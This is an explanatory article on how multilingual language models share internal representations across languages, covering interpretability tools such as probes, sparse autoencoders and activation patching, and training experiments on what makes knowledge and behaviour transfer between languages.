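# Shared multilingual representations in language models and how learned behaviours transfer between languages

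## What it means for languages to share a representation

A multilingual language model is a single neural network that processes and produces text in many languages. Its developers train it on text from all of them, usually with much more English than any other language. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has asked whether a separate "French Claude" runs alongside a "Chinese Claude" or whether there is a common core. A correction that developers made in English would stay in English if each language used separate parts of the network, but if the languages share parts, both corrections and mistakes can spread between them.

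### From a sentence to a hidden state

Before a model can process text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The model then replaces each token with a list of numbers, its embedding. A common English word is often a single token, while rarer words, and words in languages with little training text, tend to break into several.

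The embeddings pass through a stack of layers. Small models have 16 or 24 of them, and Google's Gemma-3-27B has 62. After each layer the model holds an updated list of numbers for every token, and this list is the token's hidden state at that layer. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of methods for studying the inside of models, write the update as a sum. In simplified form:

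next state = current state + attention output + feed-forward output

Attention brings in information from other tokens in the text, and the feed-forward part transforms each token's state separately. Each layer adds to the state rather than overwriting it, so a hidden state halfway up the stack is a running total of what the earlier layers contributed. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, then turns these scores into probabilities for the next token.

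The prompt *The opposite of "small" is* and its French version, *Le contraire de "petit" est*, have hardly any tokens in common, so the model starts from different input vectors. It must also predict different tokens, *large* and *grand*. In between, the hidden states for both prompts have to carry something like "opposite of small", along with the language of the answer. The part of a hidden state that encodes the language, called its language feature, has to differ between the two prompts. How much of the rest is the same is an open question.

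A model's weights are the numbers used to compute each hidden state from the previous one, and training sets them in stages. In pretraining, developers start with random weights and train the model on billions or trillions of tokens. The model predicts a missing or upcoming token, and the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make the right token more probable. Fine-tuning trains the pretrained model further on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as harmful requests paired with refusals. It usually changes the same weights that pretraining set, and the model uses those weights for every language it handles.

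### The first surprise: Multilingual BERT

In 2019 two research groups examined Multilingual BERT, a 12-layer model pretrained on Wikipedia pages in 104 languages. The training text contained no translation pairs and no language labels. In *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?*, Pires, Schlinger and Garrette (2019) fine-tuned the model to label parts of speech in one language, then tested it in another. After fine-tuning on Urdu, it labelled 91% of Hindi words correctly. Spoken Hindi and Urdu are closely related, but Urdu is written in the Arabic script and Hindi in Devanagari, so the fine-tuning data included no labelled words in Devanagari.

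In early results, fine-tuning on English gave 87% accuracy in Bulgarian but only 49% in Japanese. Pires and colleagues suspected that word order caused the gap, since English and Bulgarian put the verb between subject and object and Japanese puts it last.

Another possible explanation is that multilingual BERT had only memorised word pieces that languages have in common, such as names. To test this, Pires and colleagues had it find the names of people, places and organisations in 16 languages. An English-only BERT did depend on overlapping word pieces, and its scores fell almost to zero when the two languages used different scripts. Multilingual BERT scored between 40% and 70% even for pairs of languages with almost no overlap.

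Wu and Dredze (2019), in *Beto, Bentz, Becas*, extended the test to five tasks and 39 languages. In one task, the model had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. With training examples only in English, it reached 82.1% accuracy in English, 74.3% in Spanish and 50.4% in Swahili. Guessing would give about 33%. Wu and Dredze also found that the model's hidden states still differed between languages. A simple classifier could tell which of 99 languages a text was in with about 96% accuracy, using the hidden states of any layer they tried.

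### Four senses of "shared"

Researchers who write that languages share a representation may mean any of these:

- similar hidden states: a sentence and its translation produce lists of numbers that lie close together;
- the same active features: the same interpretable patterns appear in the hidden states for both;
- the same weights: the computations for both languages depend on the same trained numbers;
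- the same causal role: one internal state or component does the same job in both languages, so that changing it changes the output in both.

A single neuron, one of the numbers inside a feed-forward part, often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite a hidden state as a combination of a few items from a dictionary of thousands. Each item is called a feature and corresponds to a direction in the space of hidden states. Ideally, a feature has a recognisable meaning, such as smallness or French text.

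Whether a feature counts as shared depends on a cut-off. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) labels a feature French-specific if it is active on at least 3% of tokens and at least half of the text sequences on which it is active are French. The results of such a rule depend on the mix of languages in the sample. If half the sample were English, a feature equally active in all languages would count as English-specific.

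An ordinary model has one set of weights for everything, so saying that languages share weights is informative only if it means that the model relies on the same combinations of weights in several languages. Lizzo and Heck (2026) tested this in *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* by trying to delete facts about fictional authors from models. One of their methods locates the directions in weight space that encode the facts in each language. Removing the component common to all the languages harmed performance in all of them, whereas removing a language-specific component mainly affected one language.

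A shared causal role is the kind of sharing that matters for the spread of learned behaviour. If one component produces refusals in both English and Korean, training that alters the component will alter refusals in both languages. This kind of sharing is also the hardest to establish, and much of the published evidence concerns the other kinds.

### Tools that compare

The usual measure of similarity between hidden states is the cosine of the angle between them:

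cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The numerator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. The result is 1 when the lists point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. If hidden states had only three numbers, an English request might have the state (4, 3, 1) and its French translation (4, 3, −1). The products add up to 16 + 9 − 1 = 24, each list has length √26, and the cosine is 24/26, or 0.92. An unrelated English sentence with the state (−1, 3, 1) has a cosine of only 0.35 with the English request.

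Similar states can have different effects. In the same example, if a later layer triggered a refusal whenever the third number was positive and ignored the other two, the model would refuse the English request and comply with the French one, even though the cosine between their states is 0.92. Actual hidden states often have thousands of numbers, so a difference that decides the output can be a very small part of the whole.

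A raw cosine is hard to interpret alone. Translation retrieval uses it in a test with right and wrong answers, by checking whether a sentence's translation is the nearest candidate in the other language. Pires and colleagues ran this test on Multilingual BERT with 5,000 sentence pairs, using straight-line distance instead of cosine. They averaged each sentence's hidden states into one list of numbers and computed the average shift from English to German. They then added this shift to each English sentence's list and looked for the closest German one. The correct translation was nearest more than half the time at all but the bottom layers. The same shift worked for many different sentences, which suggests that language and content are partly separable.

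Gaschi, Cerda and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Relationship between Alignment and Cross-lingual Transfer in Multilingual Transformers*, used a retrieval test on single words in context, with cosine similarity. In their stricter version a word's translation has to be closer than any other candidate in either language. They compared the retrieval scores with a measure of transfer:

transfer = (score in target language − score in English) / score in English

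For Wu and Dredze's sentence-judging results, this measure is −0.10 for Spanish and −0.39 for Swahili, where values nearer to zero mean better transfer. Across four models, five target languages and five random seeds, strict retrieval in the last layer before fine-tuning had a rank correlation of 0.82 to 0.86 with transfer, depending on the task. This strong correlation does not show that alignment produces transfer, because more training text in a language could improve both.

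A probe is a small classifier that takes hidden states or features as input and predicts a property of the text. Training a probe in one language and testing it in another shows whether the model encodes the property in a compatible way in both languages. In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025), probes trained on English features reached an F1 score of about 0.89 to 0.90 on Russian. F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1. Yet relatively few of the 20 most important features were the same across languages. A short list of top features can therefore understate how much two languages have in common.

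Feature overlap is a more systematic measure. For two texts, it is the number of features active in both divided by the number active in at least one, a ratio called intersection over union. If each text activates 14 features and they share 8, the union contains 20 and the overlap is 8/20, or 0.40. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, measured it at the last token of 300 sentences in Gemma-3-27B, averaging over all layers. Serbian made a useful test case because its speakers write it in two alphabets, with an exact letter-for-letter conversion between them.

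| Texts compared | What differs | Mean overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Serbian in Cyrillic and in Latin letters | script | 0.73 |
| English sentence and English paraphrase | wording | 0.63 |
| Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | language | 0.50 |
| English sentence and Russian paraphrase | script, language and wording | 0.39 |
| English sentence and unrelated Russian sentence | all of these and the meaning | 0.13 |

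The overlap of 0.39, which peaks at 0.57 in the lower-middle layers, is substantial given that unrelated text has an overlap of 0.13 and that rewording a sentence within English already lowers the overlap to 0.63. Jermyn and Gurnee (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, found that the overlap between English and French rises with the length of the text, so comparisons between studies need some care.

The logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, is a quick way to inspect a single hidden state. It takes a state from a middle layer and applies the conversion into words that the model normally applies only after the last layer, to see which word the state is closest to. This is possible because the hidden state is a running total that each layer adds to. In the middle layers, the closest word for the French prompt may be English, though researchers disagree about what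 that would mean.

All these tools observe the model without intervening in its computation, so their evidence is correlational. *Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) points out that a successful probe shows that information is present in the hidden states, but not whether the model uses it. The 2019 transfer experiments did intervene, by fine-tuning the model. The Urdu experiment is therefore good causal evidence that training in one language changes performance in another, though it does not show which internal component was responsible for the change.

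### Tools that intervene

To find out what an internal state does, researchers change it and watch the output. In activation patching they copy a hidden state from one run of the model into another. Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*, illustrate the procedure with a translation task:

1. The model translates the word for "mill" from Spanish to English, and in a separate run from Polish to Russian. The researchers record the hidden states at the last token of the source word, from a chosen layer upwards, and average them.
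2. The model starts on a different task, translating *seelik*, Estonian for "skirt", into French.
3. At the corresponding position and layers, the researchers overwrite the hidden states for "skirt" with the averaged ones for "mill".
4. If the model now writes *moulin*, French for "mill", the patch has changed the concept and left the output language alone.

The patch contained nothing from French or Estonian. If the recorded states had been specific to Spanish, English, Polish or Russian, they would have been very unlikely to produce the right French word. Körner and colleagues ran such tests on 256 pairs of concepts in EuroLLM-1.7B, a small model for mainly European languages. For most of the language pairs tested, the patched model produced the new concept at least as accurately as the unpatched model did when asked to translate it directly.

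A patch might also improve the output because it carries general information, such as "this is a translation task", that would help whatever concept it came from. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) includes a suitable control for this. The researchers copy a state from a high-resource run into the matching low-resource run, then repeat the experiment with a state from a different, randomly assigned example. If this shuffled patch helps as much as the matched one, the content of the example cannot be the cause.

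Researchers can also add a direction to a hidden state, or remove one. Srivastav found the direction that best separated English from Chinese in Qwen 3.5-2B and added it while the model was processing English prompts. Adding it at high strength at layer 18 made 99% of the output characters Chinese, compared with 3% for random directions of the same size, so disturbing the hidden state was not enough to cause the switch. Deleting the language direction in early or middle layers left Chinese output at its normal level, but deleting it in the final layer cut the share of Chinese characters from 89% to 18%. A direction can therefore separate two languages at a layer where the model does not depend on it, perhaps because later layers can recover the same information from elsewhere.

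Features can also be active across languages without having a clear causal role. In *Recurrence Is Not Enough*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) looked for features that start a translation in two Gemma models. They varied the source language, the target language and the language of the instruction, and in each model they found 22 features that were active in all four of their search settings. They then measured translation quality with each feature's activation doubled and with it set to zero. A feature that promotes translation should improve quality when doubled and reduce it when set to zero. Only one feature in each model clearly did both. In Gemma 2, doubling this feature raised the quality score by 2.3 to 5.2 points, and setting it to zero lowered the score by 0.5 to 5.9. Most of the other 21 had small effects or effects that changed sign between settings. The successful features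 generalised well, and in Gemma 2 the pattern held in all 23 language settings tested.

Anthropic's researchers found a milder version of the problem in a 2025 study published on the company's Transformer Circuits Thread. They had Claude 3.5 Haiku complete a prompt asking for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of 27 features they had identified as multilingual, 20 were active for all three prompts, but only 10 were among the influential features for all three. To test whether features played a causal role, they suppressed those for "antonym" and inserted those for "synonym" from an English prompt. The model then gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt. The intervention used six times the features' natural strength, though it began to work at about four times in every language. This is good evidence that the three languages share the operation, but the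 need for so strong an intervention suggests that the researchers had found only part of the mechanism.

### Capabilities and behaviours

Cross-lingual transfer is a change in what a model knows or does in one language that results from training in another. A capability is something the model can do, such as labelling parts of speech or answering a chemistry question, and is naturally measured by accuracy. A behaviour is something the model tends to do when it could do otherwise, such as refusing a request, flattering the user or recommending a doctor. It is naturally measured as a rate, for example the share of harmful requests that the model refuses.

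A capability can transfer between languages even when a learned behaviour does not. For example, a model may understand a dangerous request equally well in English and Swahili but refuse it only in English. Failures of the two kinds of transfer are easy to confuse. A low refusal rate in a low-resource language may mean that safety training did not carry over, or that the model failed to understand the question and wrote something useless.

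Körner and colleagues ran into this confusion in their translation tests. The unpatched model sometimes copied French words that look like English ones, such as *coin* ("corner"), instead of translating them. When a patch improved the score, part of the gain came from the model translating words it would otherwise have copied. The patch had made the model less likely to copy, but not necessarily better able to translate.

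An example from Srivastav suggests a similar separation for safety behaviour. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct answered a harmful request with a refusal in Spanish. When Srivastav pushed the hidden states towards English at layer 5, the model refused in English instead. This shows that an intervention can change the language of an answer without removing the refusal, but one response from one small model cannot establish how far refusals carry across languages.

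## How shared representations form during training

The pretraining objective measures only how well a model predicts text. It does not reward similar hidden states for *house* and *casa*, and the training text usually carries no language labels. If a model uses the same components for different languages, it is because sharing them helps it predict text.

### Pressures towards sharing and separation

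For each batch of text, the training procedure adjusts the weights using a gradient, which lists how a small change in each weight would alter the prediction error. If a Spanish sentence about a house and an English one produce similar gradients, training on the Spanish sentence also improves the model's English. If the gradients are at right angles, the model has to learn about houses separately in each language, using different combinations of weights. If they point in opposite directions, training on each language undoes part of what the model learned from the other.

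Learning the same concept separately for each language uses up more of a model's limited weights. In *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, Riemenschneider and Frank (2025) propose that models begin with separate representations for words such as *house*, *casa* and *Haus*, then merge them into a more compact representation of a dwelling once they lack the capacity to memorise each language separately.

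The model has to keep track of which language a text is in, because the next token must be in the right language. Language also gives clues about content, since Greek text mentions Athens more often than Spanish text does. Early in training, before the model has learned facts about particular people, the language of a sentence may be one of the best clues to where someone was born. A model that relies on this clue benefits from keeping its Greek and Spanish hidden states apart.

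### Early experiments and cloned languages

In 2020 several groups tried to isolate the causes of sharing by altering BERT and its training data. Karthikeyan K and colleagues, and separately Dufter and Schütze, created an artificial second language by copying English text and replacing its symbols with new ones. The copy kept the grammar and meaning of English but shared none of its vocabulary. K and colleagues found that shared vocabulary contributed little to transfer, while the depth of the network mattered a lot. Dufter and Schütze found that limited capacity helped a model become multilingual, and that too many parameters could make it less so. Conneau and colleagues found better transfer when the languages shared the weights of the top layers.

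In *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation*, Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) used the copying method to study the balance between languages. They trained models with 85 million parameters, not counting embeddings, on 1.2 billion tokens of English books. They randomly assigned each passage to English-1 or English-2, two copies of English with the same words but different token numbers. The table gives the models' perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

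| Training text | Perplexity in English-1 | Perplexity in English-2 |
|---|---|---|
| All in English-1 | 21.9 | – |
| Half as much text, all in English-1 | 25.3 | – |
| A tenth as much text, all in English-1 | 48.4 | – |
| 50% English-1, 50% English-2 | 26.1 | 26.1 |
| 90% English-1, 10% English-2 | 22.5 | 32.8 |

The balanced model did worse than a model trained on only half as much text, all in one language. Although the two languages were identical apart from their symbols, the balanced model had in effect learned English twice. The embeddings of equivalent tokens had an average cosine similarity of only 0.02. Models therefore do not automatically share representations between languages, even when every detail could be shared.

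With a 90/10 split, the model reached a perplexity of 32.8 in the rarer language. A model trained only on that language would need about twice as much text to match it. Equivalent passages in the two languages also produced similar gradients, with an average cosine of 0.53 compared with 0.07 in the balanced model, so training on a passage in one language now improved the model's predictions in the other. One plausible reason is that the model learns the dominant language first and can then reuse what it has learned, which is easier than building a second system from little data.

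The number of languages mattered too. With ten equally common clones of English, the model did as well in each clone as a single-language model trained on 1.7 times as much text as that clone had. When one clone made up half the training text, the figure for the other nine rose to 3.6 times. Schäfer and colleagues suggest that limited capacity forces a model to share representations when it has so many languages. A model of this size may have room for two separate copies of English but not for ten.

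Language imbalance had a much weaker effect on English and French than on the cloned languages. With 90% English text and separate vocabularies, French did about as well as it would have with 1.05 times as much French text. This rose to 1.27 times when the languages shared tokens for identical word pieces. Hidden states were no more similar across the two languages than in the balanced model, and the benefit disappeared with longer training. The clone experiments show that a dominant language can encourage sharing, but the English and French experiments do not establish that it does so for real languages.

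### Facts in two synthetic languages

*Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (Blum, Filippova and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, gives the most detailed account of what keeps a model's representations of different languages separate. The team trained small transformers from scratch on invented facts. The models typically had six layers and about 2 million parameters, so the team could train many of them and change one property of the data at a time.

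The facts give the city and year of a person's birth or death. Each synthetic language is a set of templates made of random tokens, with gaps for the name and the answer. In one dataset, the sentence giving Aaliyah Anderson's birthplace is *1922 cel 117 Aaliyah Anderson top Barcel Sheffield* in the first language and *Aaliyah Anderson hat Aust meet V from Wh Sheffield* in the second. By default, the two languages' templates share no tokens, but names, cities and years are spelled the same in both.

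Blum and colleagues divided the facts into two groups. Parallel facts appeared in the training data in every template of both languages. The other facts appeared in only one language, with at least one of that language's templates held back. In the within-language test, the model had to complete a held-back template in the language in which it had learned the fact, and in the cross-language test, a template in the other language. The team varied the share of parallel facts from 0 to 30% in steps of two percentage points and kept the total amount of training data constant.

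All the models exceeded 99% accuracy within a language, but their accuracy across languages ranged from about 40% to 100%. So a model can give a fact correctly in one language and get it wrong in another. Transfer also varied by type of fact. One model gave every year correctly across languages but not every city, though it gave every city correctly in the original language.

#### The unification score

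To see what separated good models from bad ones, Blum and colleagues recorded the hidden states at the token just before the answer and joined those from all layers into one long list. They then measured how much a change of language altered the representation of a fact:

unification = average over facts of [ sim(X, Y) / sim(X, X) ]

Here X is the set of hidden states for statements of the fact in one language, Y is the corresponding set in the other language, and sim is the average cosine between members of the two sets. sim(X, X) compares each statement with the others in its own language. If statements of Aaliyah Anderson's birthplace have an average cosine of 0.9 within a language and 0.45 between languages, the score for that fact is 0.45/0.9, or 0.5. A score of 1 means that changing the language makes no more difference than changing the template.

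Across training runs, the score had a correlation of 0.97 with cross-language accuracy. A second version, which used gradients instead of hidden states, had a correlation of 0.94. The gradient version measures something closer to the cause of transfer, because when gradients are similar, learning a fact in either language changes the weights in a similar way.

The score needs only training examples, so developers could use it without setting facts aside for a cross-language test. In an experiment with 110 training runs, choosing the run with the best score worked as well as choosing with a small cross-language test set. The score is less useful by itself at the start of training, because an untrained model has not yet learned to distinguish the languages and so has a score of about 1. Blum and colleagues therefore multiplied the score by accuracy within a language to choose between checkpoints,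 which are copies of a model saved at different points in training.

Blum and colleagues tracked two models during training that differed only in their share of parallel facts, 8% in one and 30% in the other. The 8% model went through an early phase in which its hidden states were grouped more by language than by meaning, and it never achieved full transfer. The 30% model skipped this phase and reached 100% transfer. Blum and colleagues conclude that facts transfer if and only if the model develops unified representations early. The correlations alone cannot prove this, because the share of parallel facts also correlated strongly with transfer. Experiments that altered the data in other ways provide better evidence.

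#### Informativeness and extractability

Blum and colleagues attribute separation to two properties of the language feature. Language is informative if knowing it helps to predict the answer, and extractable if it is easy to recognise from the text. They draw on earlier work showing that neural networks tend to first learn the features that explain most of the variation in the data, and that easily learned features take up more of the hidden state. When language is both informative and extractable, the model should learn to recognise it before it learns individual facts.

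A small example shows how language can be informative. Suppose half the people in a dataset were born in Athens and half in Madrid. A model with no other clue should give each city a probability of 50%, and its average prediction error, measured as the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the right answer, is ln 2, or 0.69. Now suppose that 80% of the births in Greek text are in Athens and 80% of those in Spanish text are in Madrid. A model that has learned only to recognise the language can lower its error to

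−(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.50

The reduction of 0.19 is the mutual information between language and city. It would be zero if each city were equally common in both languages. Once the model has learned where each person was born, the language gives it no further information about the city, but by then it may already have separate representations for the two languages.

To test informativeness, Blum and colleagues started with datasets that had less than 10% parallel facts and in which some cities and years happened to be more common in one language. They then created new facts and added them in two ways. In the balanced version, the new facts made every city and year equally common in both languages. In the imbalanced version, they added the same facts to the language where the answers were already more common. Cross-language accuracy was consistently lowest in the imbalanced version.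 Balancing the answers improved transfer even when the dataset contained no parallel facts.

To test extractability, the researchers changed the tokenizer. With the default tokenizer, every word was one token, so almost any token in a template gave away the language. Splitting the text into single letters made the language harder to recognise, because both languages used the same letters. A third version also used single letters, but put one language's templates in lower case and the other's in capitals. For the same share of parallel facts, the models with only lower-case letters always transferred best. Their comparison with the capitals version is the most useful, because only the capitalisation of one language's templates differed.

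Adding more templates to each language also improved transfer substantially, probably because it gave the model more unrelated patterns to group into two languages. Neither ten times as many facts nor ten times as much training helped.

Models one-tenth and ten times the usual size gave similar results, which is evidence against the idea that limited capacity drives sharing. But all these models had enough capacity for near-perfect recall within each language, so capacity may never have been scarce. If so, the experiment provides little evidence about what happens when capacity is limited.

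The synthetic setting is limited to two languages without grammar, and the answers are spelled the same in both. The tests cover only single facts about a person, not behaviours such as refusal, and they do not show whether unified representations also help a model combine several facts. The experiments do show that the statistics of the training data can determine whether a fact transfers, even when the model has learned the fact perfectly.

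### Script, vocabulary and translated text

Real languages differ in how easy they are to recognise. A single Greek letter is enough to identify Greek, whereas Italian and Spanish share an alphabet and many word pieces. Blum and colleagues use this to explain some puzzling results from earlier research. Greek is an Indo-European language, but models' performance in it correlates only weakly with their performance in other European languages. Indonesian is unrelated to English but uses the Latin alphabet, and facts transfer between the two better than between English and other Asian languages.

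Blum and colleagues tested four recent models with 3 to 7 billion parameters and found that they answered factual questions more consistently between English and another language when the two languages shared more tokens. To measure this overlap, they tokenized translated sentences and divided the number of tokens shared with English by the number used in either language. The correlation between overlap and consistency averaged 0.69 and ranged from 0.43 to 0.85 between models. For facts from Japanese or Chinese sources, however, overlap explained less than 1% of the variation in accuracy. Languages with overlapping vocabularies also tend to be related and to have similar grammar, so the correlation does not isolate the effect of shared tokens.

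The Dravidian languages of southern India are an exception. Riemenschneider and Frank found that Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu activated similar neurons for the same concepts, although each has its own script. A distinctive script may make separation more likely, but evidently does not guarantee it.

Findings conflict most clearly on parallel data. In the synthetic experiments, more parallel facts led to better transfer, and Blum and colleagues suggest that these facts work partly by making language less informative. Leino and Tiedemann (2026), in *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations*, found that parallel data had little effect in a more realistic setting. They trained four models of 1.4 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, about 80% English and 20% Finnish, with translated sentence pairs making up 0, 1, 2 or 5% of the text.

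By the end of training, all four models represented English and Finnish sentences in similar ways in their middle layers. A measure of correlation between the hidden states of translated sentences peaked at about 0.7 in every model. In each model, close to 60% of the neurons in the most language-neutral layers gave almost no indication of which language the text was in. The model without parallel data had slightly more neurons that strongly indicated one language, but otherwise there was no clear trend.

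Parallel data may have helped shared representations form sooner. Leino and Tiedemann added a language direction to the hidden states to make the models continue English stories in Finnish. Another language model then rated how well the continuations fitted the stories. During the first 20,000 of about 95,000 training steps, the model with 5% parallel data lost the least coherence compared with ordinary Finnish continuations, and the model with none lost the most. This advantage had largely disappeared by the end of training.

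The two studies may conflict partly because they measured different things. Leino and Tiedemann compared hidden states and steered the output language, but did not test whether a fact learned only in Finnish was available in English. "Parallel" also means different things in the two studies. In the synthetic data, a parallel fact is any fact that the model reads in both languages. Ordinary web text in English and Finnish must contain many such facts, even if no sentence is a translation of another, and it may also contain translations that the filters missed. The model with 0% parallel data was therefore probably not comparable to a model trained on synthetic data with no parallel facts.

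Körner and colleagues patched concepts between languages in EuroLLM, a model trained mainly on European languages. Its training data included parallel text throughout. For the first 90% of training, most of this text paired English with another language. In the last 10%, it also paired non-English languages with each other. Translation then improved, particularly for less common languages such as Estonian, Finnish and Polish. Körner and colleagues suggest that the new parallel data helped, but the developers also raised the share of high-quality text from 9% to 34% at the same point, so either change could explain the improvement.

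### From separate to shared neurons

Riemenschneider and Frank examined checkpoints from the training of BLOOM, an openly available multilingual model, to see whether languages start out separate and merge or share components from the beginning. Experiments on finished models cannot show this. They studied a version with 560 million parameters in most detail and confirmed the main results on one with 7 billion.

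After 1,000 steps of model training, probes trained to identify the language of a text from a hidden state did well at every layer. After 400,000 steps, their accuracy had fallen to 57% in the first layer. It also dipped in the middle layers and recovered towards the final layers, where the model has to choose a token in the right language.

They then looked for neurons that respond to particular concepts. For each of 200 concepts, such as *earthquake* or *joy*, they collected sentences with and without the concept and translated them into BLOOM's other languages. In each language they ranked neurons by how well their activation distinguished the two groups. Early in training, the top 500 neurons for a concept differed greatly between languages. By the end, any two languages shared about 80 of them on average. The overlap was greatest in layers 10 to 17 of 24.

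To test what these neurons do, Riemenschneider and Frank set the top 500 for a concept to their typical values and had the model generate text without a prompt. When they used neurons identified from Spanish sentences about earthquakes, the model wrote about earthquakes in Spanish after 10,000 training steps. After 400,000 steps, the corresponding neurons made it write about them in English. The neurons were still connected to the concept but no longer determined the language. This is causal evidence for a shift from language-specific to shared representations, and it fits the compression hypothesis. It does not show that a shortage of capacity caused the shift, because they did not vary capacity.

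Leino and Tiedemann saw what looks like the opposite trend, with the number of language-specific neurons falling sharply at first and then rising for the rest of training. The two findings are compatible if different layers specialise in different ways. Most of the strongly language-specific neurons in their models were in the first and last few layers, while the shared concept neurons in BLOOM were concentrated in the middle layers. Because a model can develop more of both, counting language-specific neurons across the whole network is a poor way to measure sharing.

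### How early sharing begins

Körner and colleagues reached a different conclusion about the order in which English and shared representations form. They repeated their patching experiment on 26 checkpoints of EuroLLM with two kinds of patch. One was an average of hidden states from translations between many languages other than English, and the other came from a task in which the model copied an English word. If the model had developed English representations before shared ones, the English patch should have worked well earlier in training than the multilingual patch.

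The English patch and the mixed patch developed in similar ways. When the model had to answer in English, the English patch was better at first, but only by a small margin. When it had to answer in Chinese or Russian, the mixed patch was at least as good from the start. Körner and colleagues conclude that language-specific representations did not clearly come before shared ones. Their test is more direct than a comparison of neurons, because a patch succeeds only if the model can use it to produce the right word.

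The disagreement may be due to when the first checkpoint was saved. EuroLLM's first checkpoint came after about 48 billion tokens. In *Copy First, Translate Later*, Körner, Matveev and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the same size (1.7 billion parameters) on nine languages and saved a checkpoint every 185 million tokens. Half the text was English, and they added no parallel data. They tested each checkpoint by giving it five examples of translated words and asking it to translate a sixth.

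For roughly the first 11 billion tokens of training, the model relied on copying. At the peak, 56% of its answers wrongly repeated the source word or one of the examples. Copying sometimes works, since Spanish *incorrectamente* is also a valid Portuguese word. But when asked to translate German *irrtümlich* ("mistaken") into French, the model copied the first token, *irr*, and completed it as *irréparable*.

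After about 11 billion tokens, the model began to translate words that have no tokens in common with their translations. Shared vocabulary had helped it early on, but it was now developing a more general method. To locate that method, the team built hybrid models from the bottom and top layers of the final model and the middle layers of an earlier checkpoint. With middle layers from 18.8 billion tokens, the hybrid was 90% as accurate as the final model, and with those from 25 billion, 98%. The unaltered model at 18.8 billion tokens was still well below its final accuracy. The shared middle layers were therefore largely complete before the rest of the network could make full use of them.

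If EuroLLM developed at a similar pace, any language-specific phase would have ended before its first checkpoint. "Early" would then mean different things in the two accounts, because BLOOM's languages separate and merge over the first part of training, while EuroLLM's are already merged when the observations begin. This is an inference, since the models differ in data and languages, and the nine-language model was still improving when training stopped, with a final translation accuracy of only 32%.

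### The effect of the training mixture

English makes up a large part of most multilingual models' training text, so the shared representation could be a by-product of one language's dominance. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* tested this by training 12-layer models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with the English share ranging from 90% to 20%, the point at which all five languages had equal shares. Another model was trained on equal parts of the other four languages and no English.

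The researchers trained cross-layer transcoders, which are relatives of sparse autoencoders that describe a model's feed-forward computations in terms of features. For each feature they calculated how evenly its activity was spread over the five languages:

multilingual score = −(Σ pₗ ln pₗ) / ln 5

where pₗ is the share of the feature's active text sequences that are in language l. The score is 0 for a feature that is active in only one language and 1 for a feature that is equally active in all five. If a feature were active equally often in French and German and never in the others, its score would be ln 2 / ln 5, or 0.43.

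In all the mixtures, the average score was low in the first layers, rose in the middle and fell towards the end. The model trained without English showed the same pattern, peaking in layers 5 and 6. Shared representations can therefore form in the middle layers without a dominant language, though a dominant language does influence what the model shares. As the proportion of English in the mixture grew, the overlap between English features and those of the other languages increased from 77% to 84%.

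The researchers also trained smaller models with 4 layers, in which the multilingual score was about the same at every layer. They suggest that the pattern requires a minimum size, which would agree with K and colleagues' finding on depth. But the 4-layer models were also trained on simple children's stories instead of web text, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of depth. The score also measures only whether a feature is active in several languages, so a feature that responds to full stops would score highly without representing any shared meaning.

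The tokenizer was trained on the same amount of text in each language, but it still split many Arabic words into small fragments. The model's first layers, up to layer 3, had to reassemble these fragments before they could process the meaning. This may be one reason the models did worse in Arabic even though their middle layers shared representations across languages.

These results seem to contradict those of Schäfer and colleagues, whose balanced model represented two identical languages separately. The most obvious difference is the number of languages, since ten balanced clones did benefit from one another. The cloned pairs also shared no tokens, whereas real languages share at least numbers, punctuation and many names. An even spread of feature activity is also a weaker test than whether text in one language improves predictions in another. By that stricter test, Schäfer and colleagues'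 balanced English–French model did not benefit from the second language either.

### Similar structure without joint training

Explanations based on capacity, vocabulary or the training mixture all assume that one model learns several languages together. In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) instead compared models that had each learned a single language, from different text and with different vocabularies. In the main experiments, English made up at most 0.1% of the training text for the other languages.

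The hidden states of two such models are not directly comparable, because each model arranges its numbers in its own way. Zhou and colleagues therefore looked for a rotation that would turn one model's hidden states into the other's. A rotation preserves the angles and distances between states, so it can work only if the two models already arrange sentences in a similar pattern. The team fitted the rotation on about 4,000 translated sentences and tested it on about 1,000 others. It raised the share of sentences whose nearest neighbour in the other model was their translation from 0.2% to 89%, averaged over 36 pairs of languages.

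They then used the same rotation to patch facts from one model into another. While a German model was completing a sentence about the capital of one country, they replaced its hidden states for that country with an English model's rotated states for a different country. In 85% of cases, the patch made the second country's capital more probable. Patches from the German model itself did so in 98% of cases, and random ones in about half. For four other target languages, the rotated patches succeeded in 66% to 85% of cases. These rates count any rise in the probability of the second country's capital, even if the model would still have given another answer.

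Each model was trained on only one language, so limited capacity cannot have caused this similarity. Zhou and colleagues attribute it to the structure that languages share and the common world they describe. The similarity was greater for languages with similar syntax and for models trained on more text. Some of the sharing in a multilingual model may therefore arise because each language would produce similar representations anyway.

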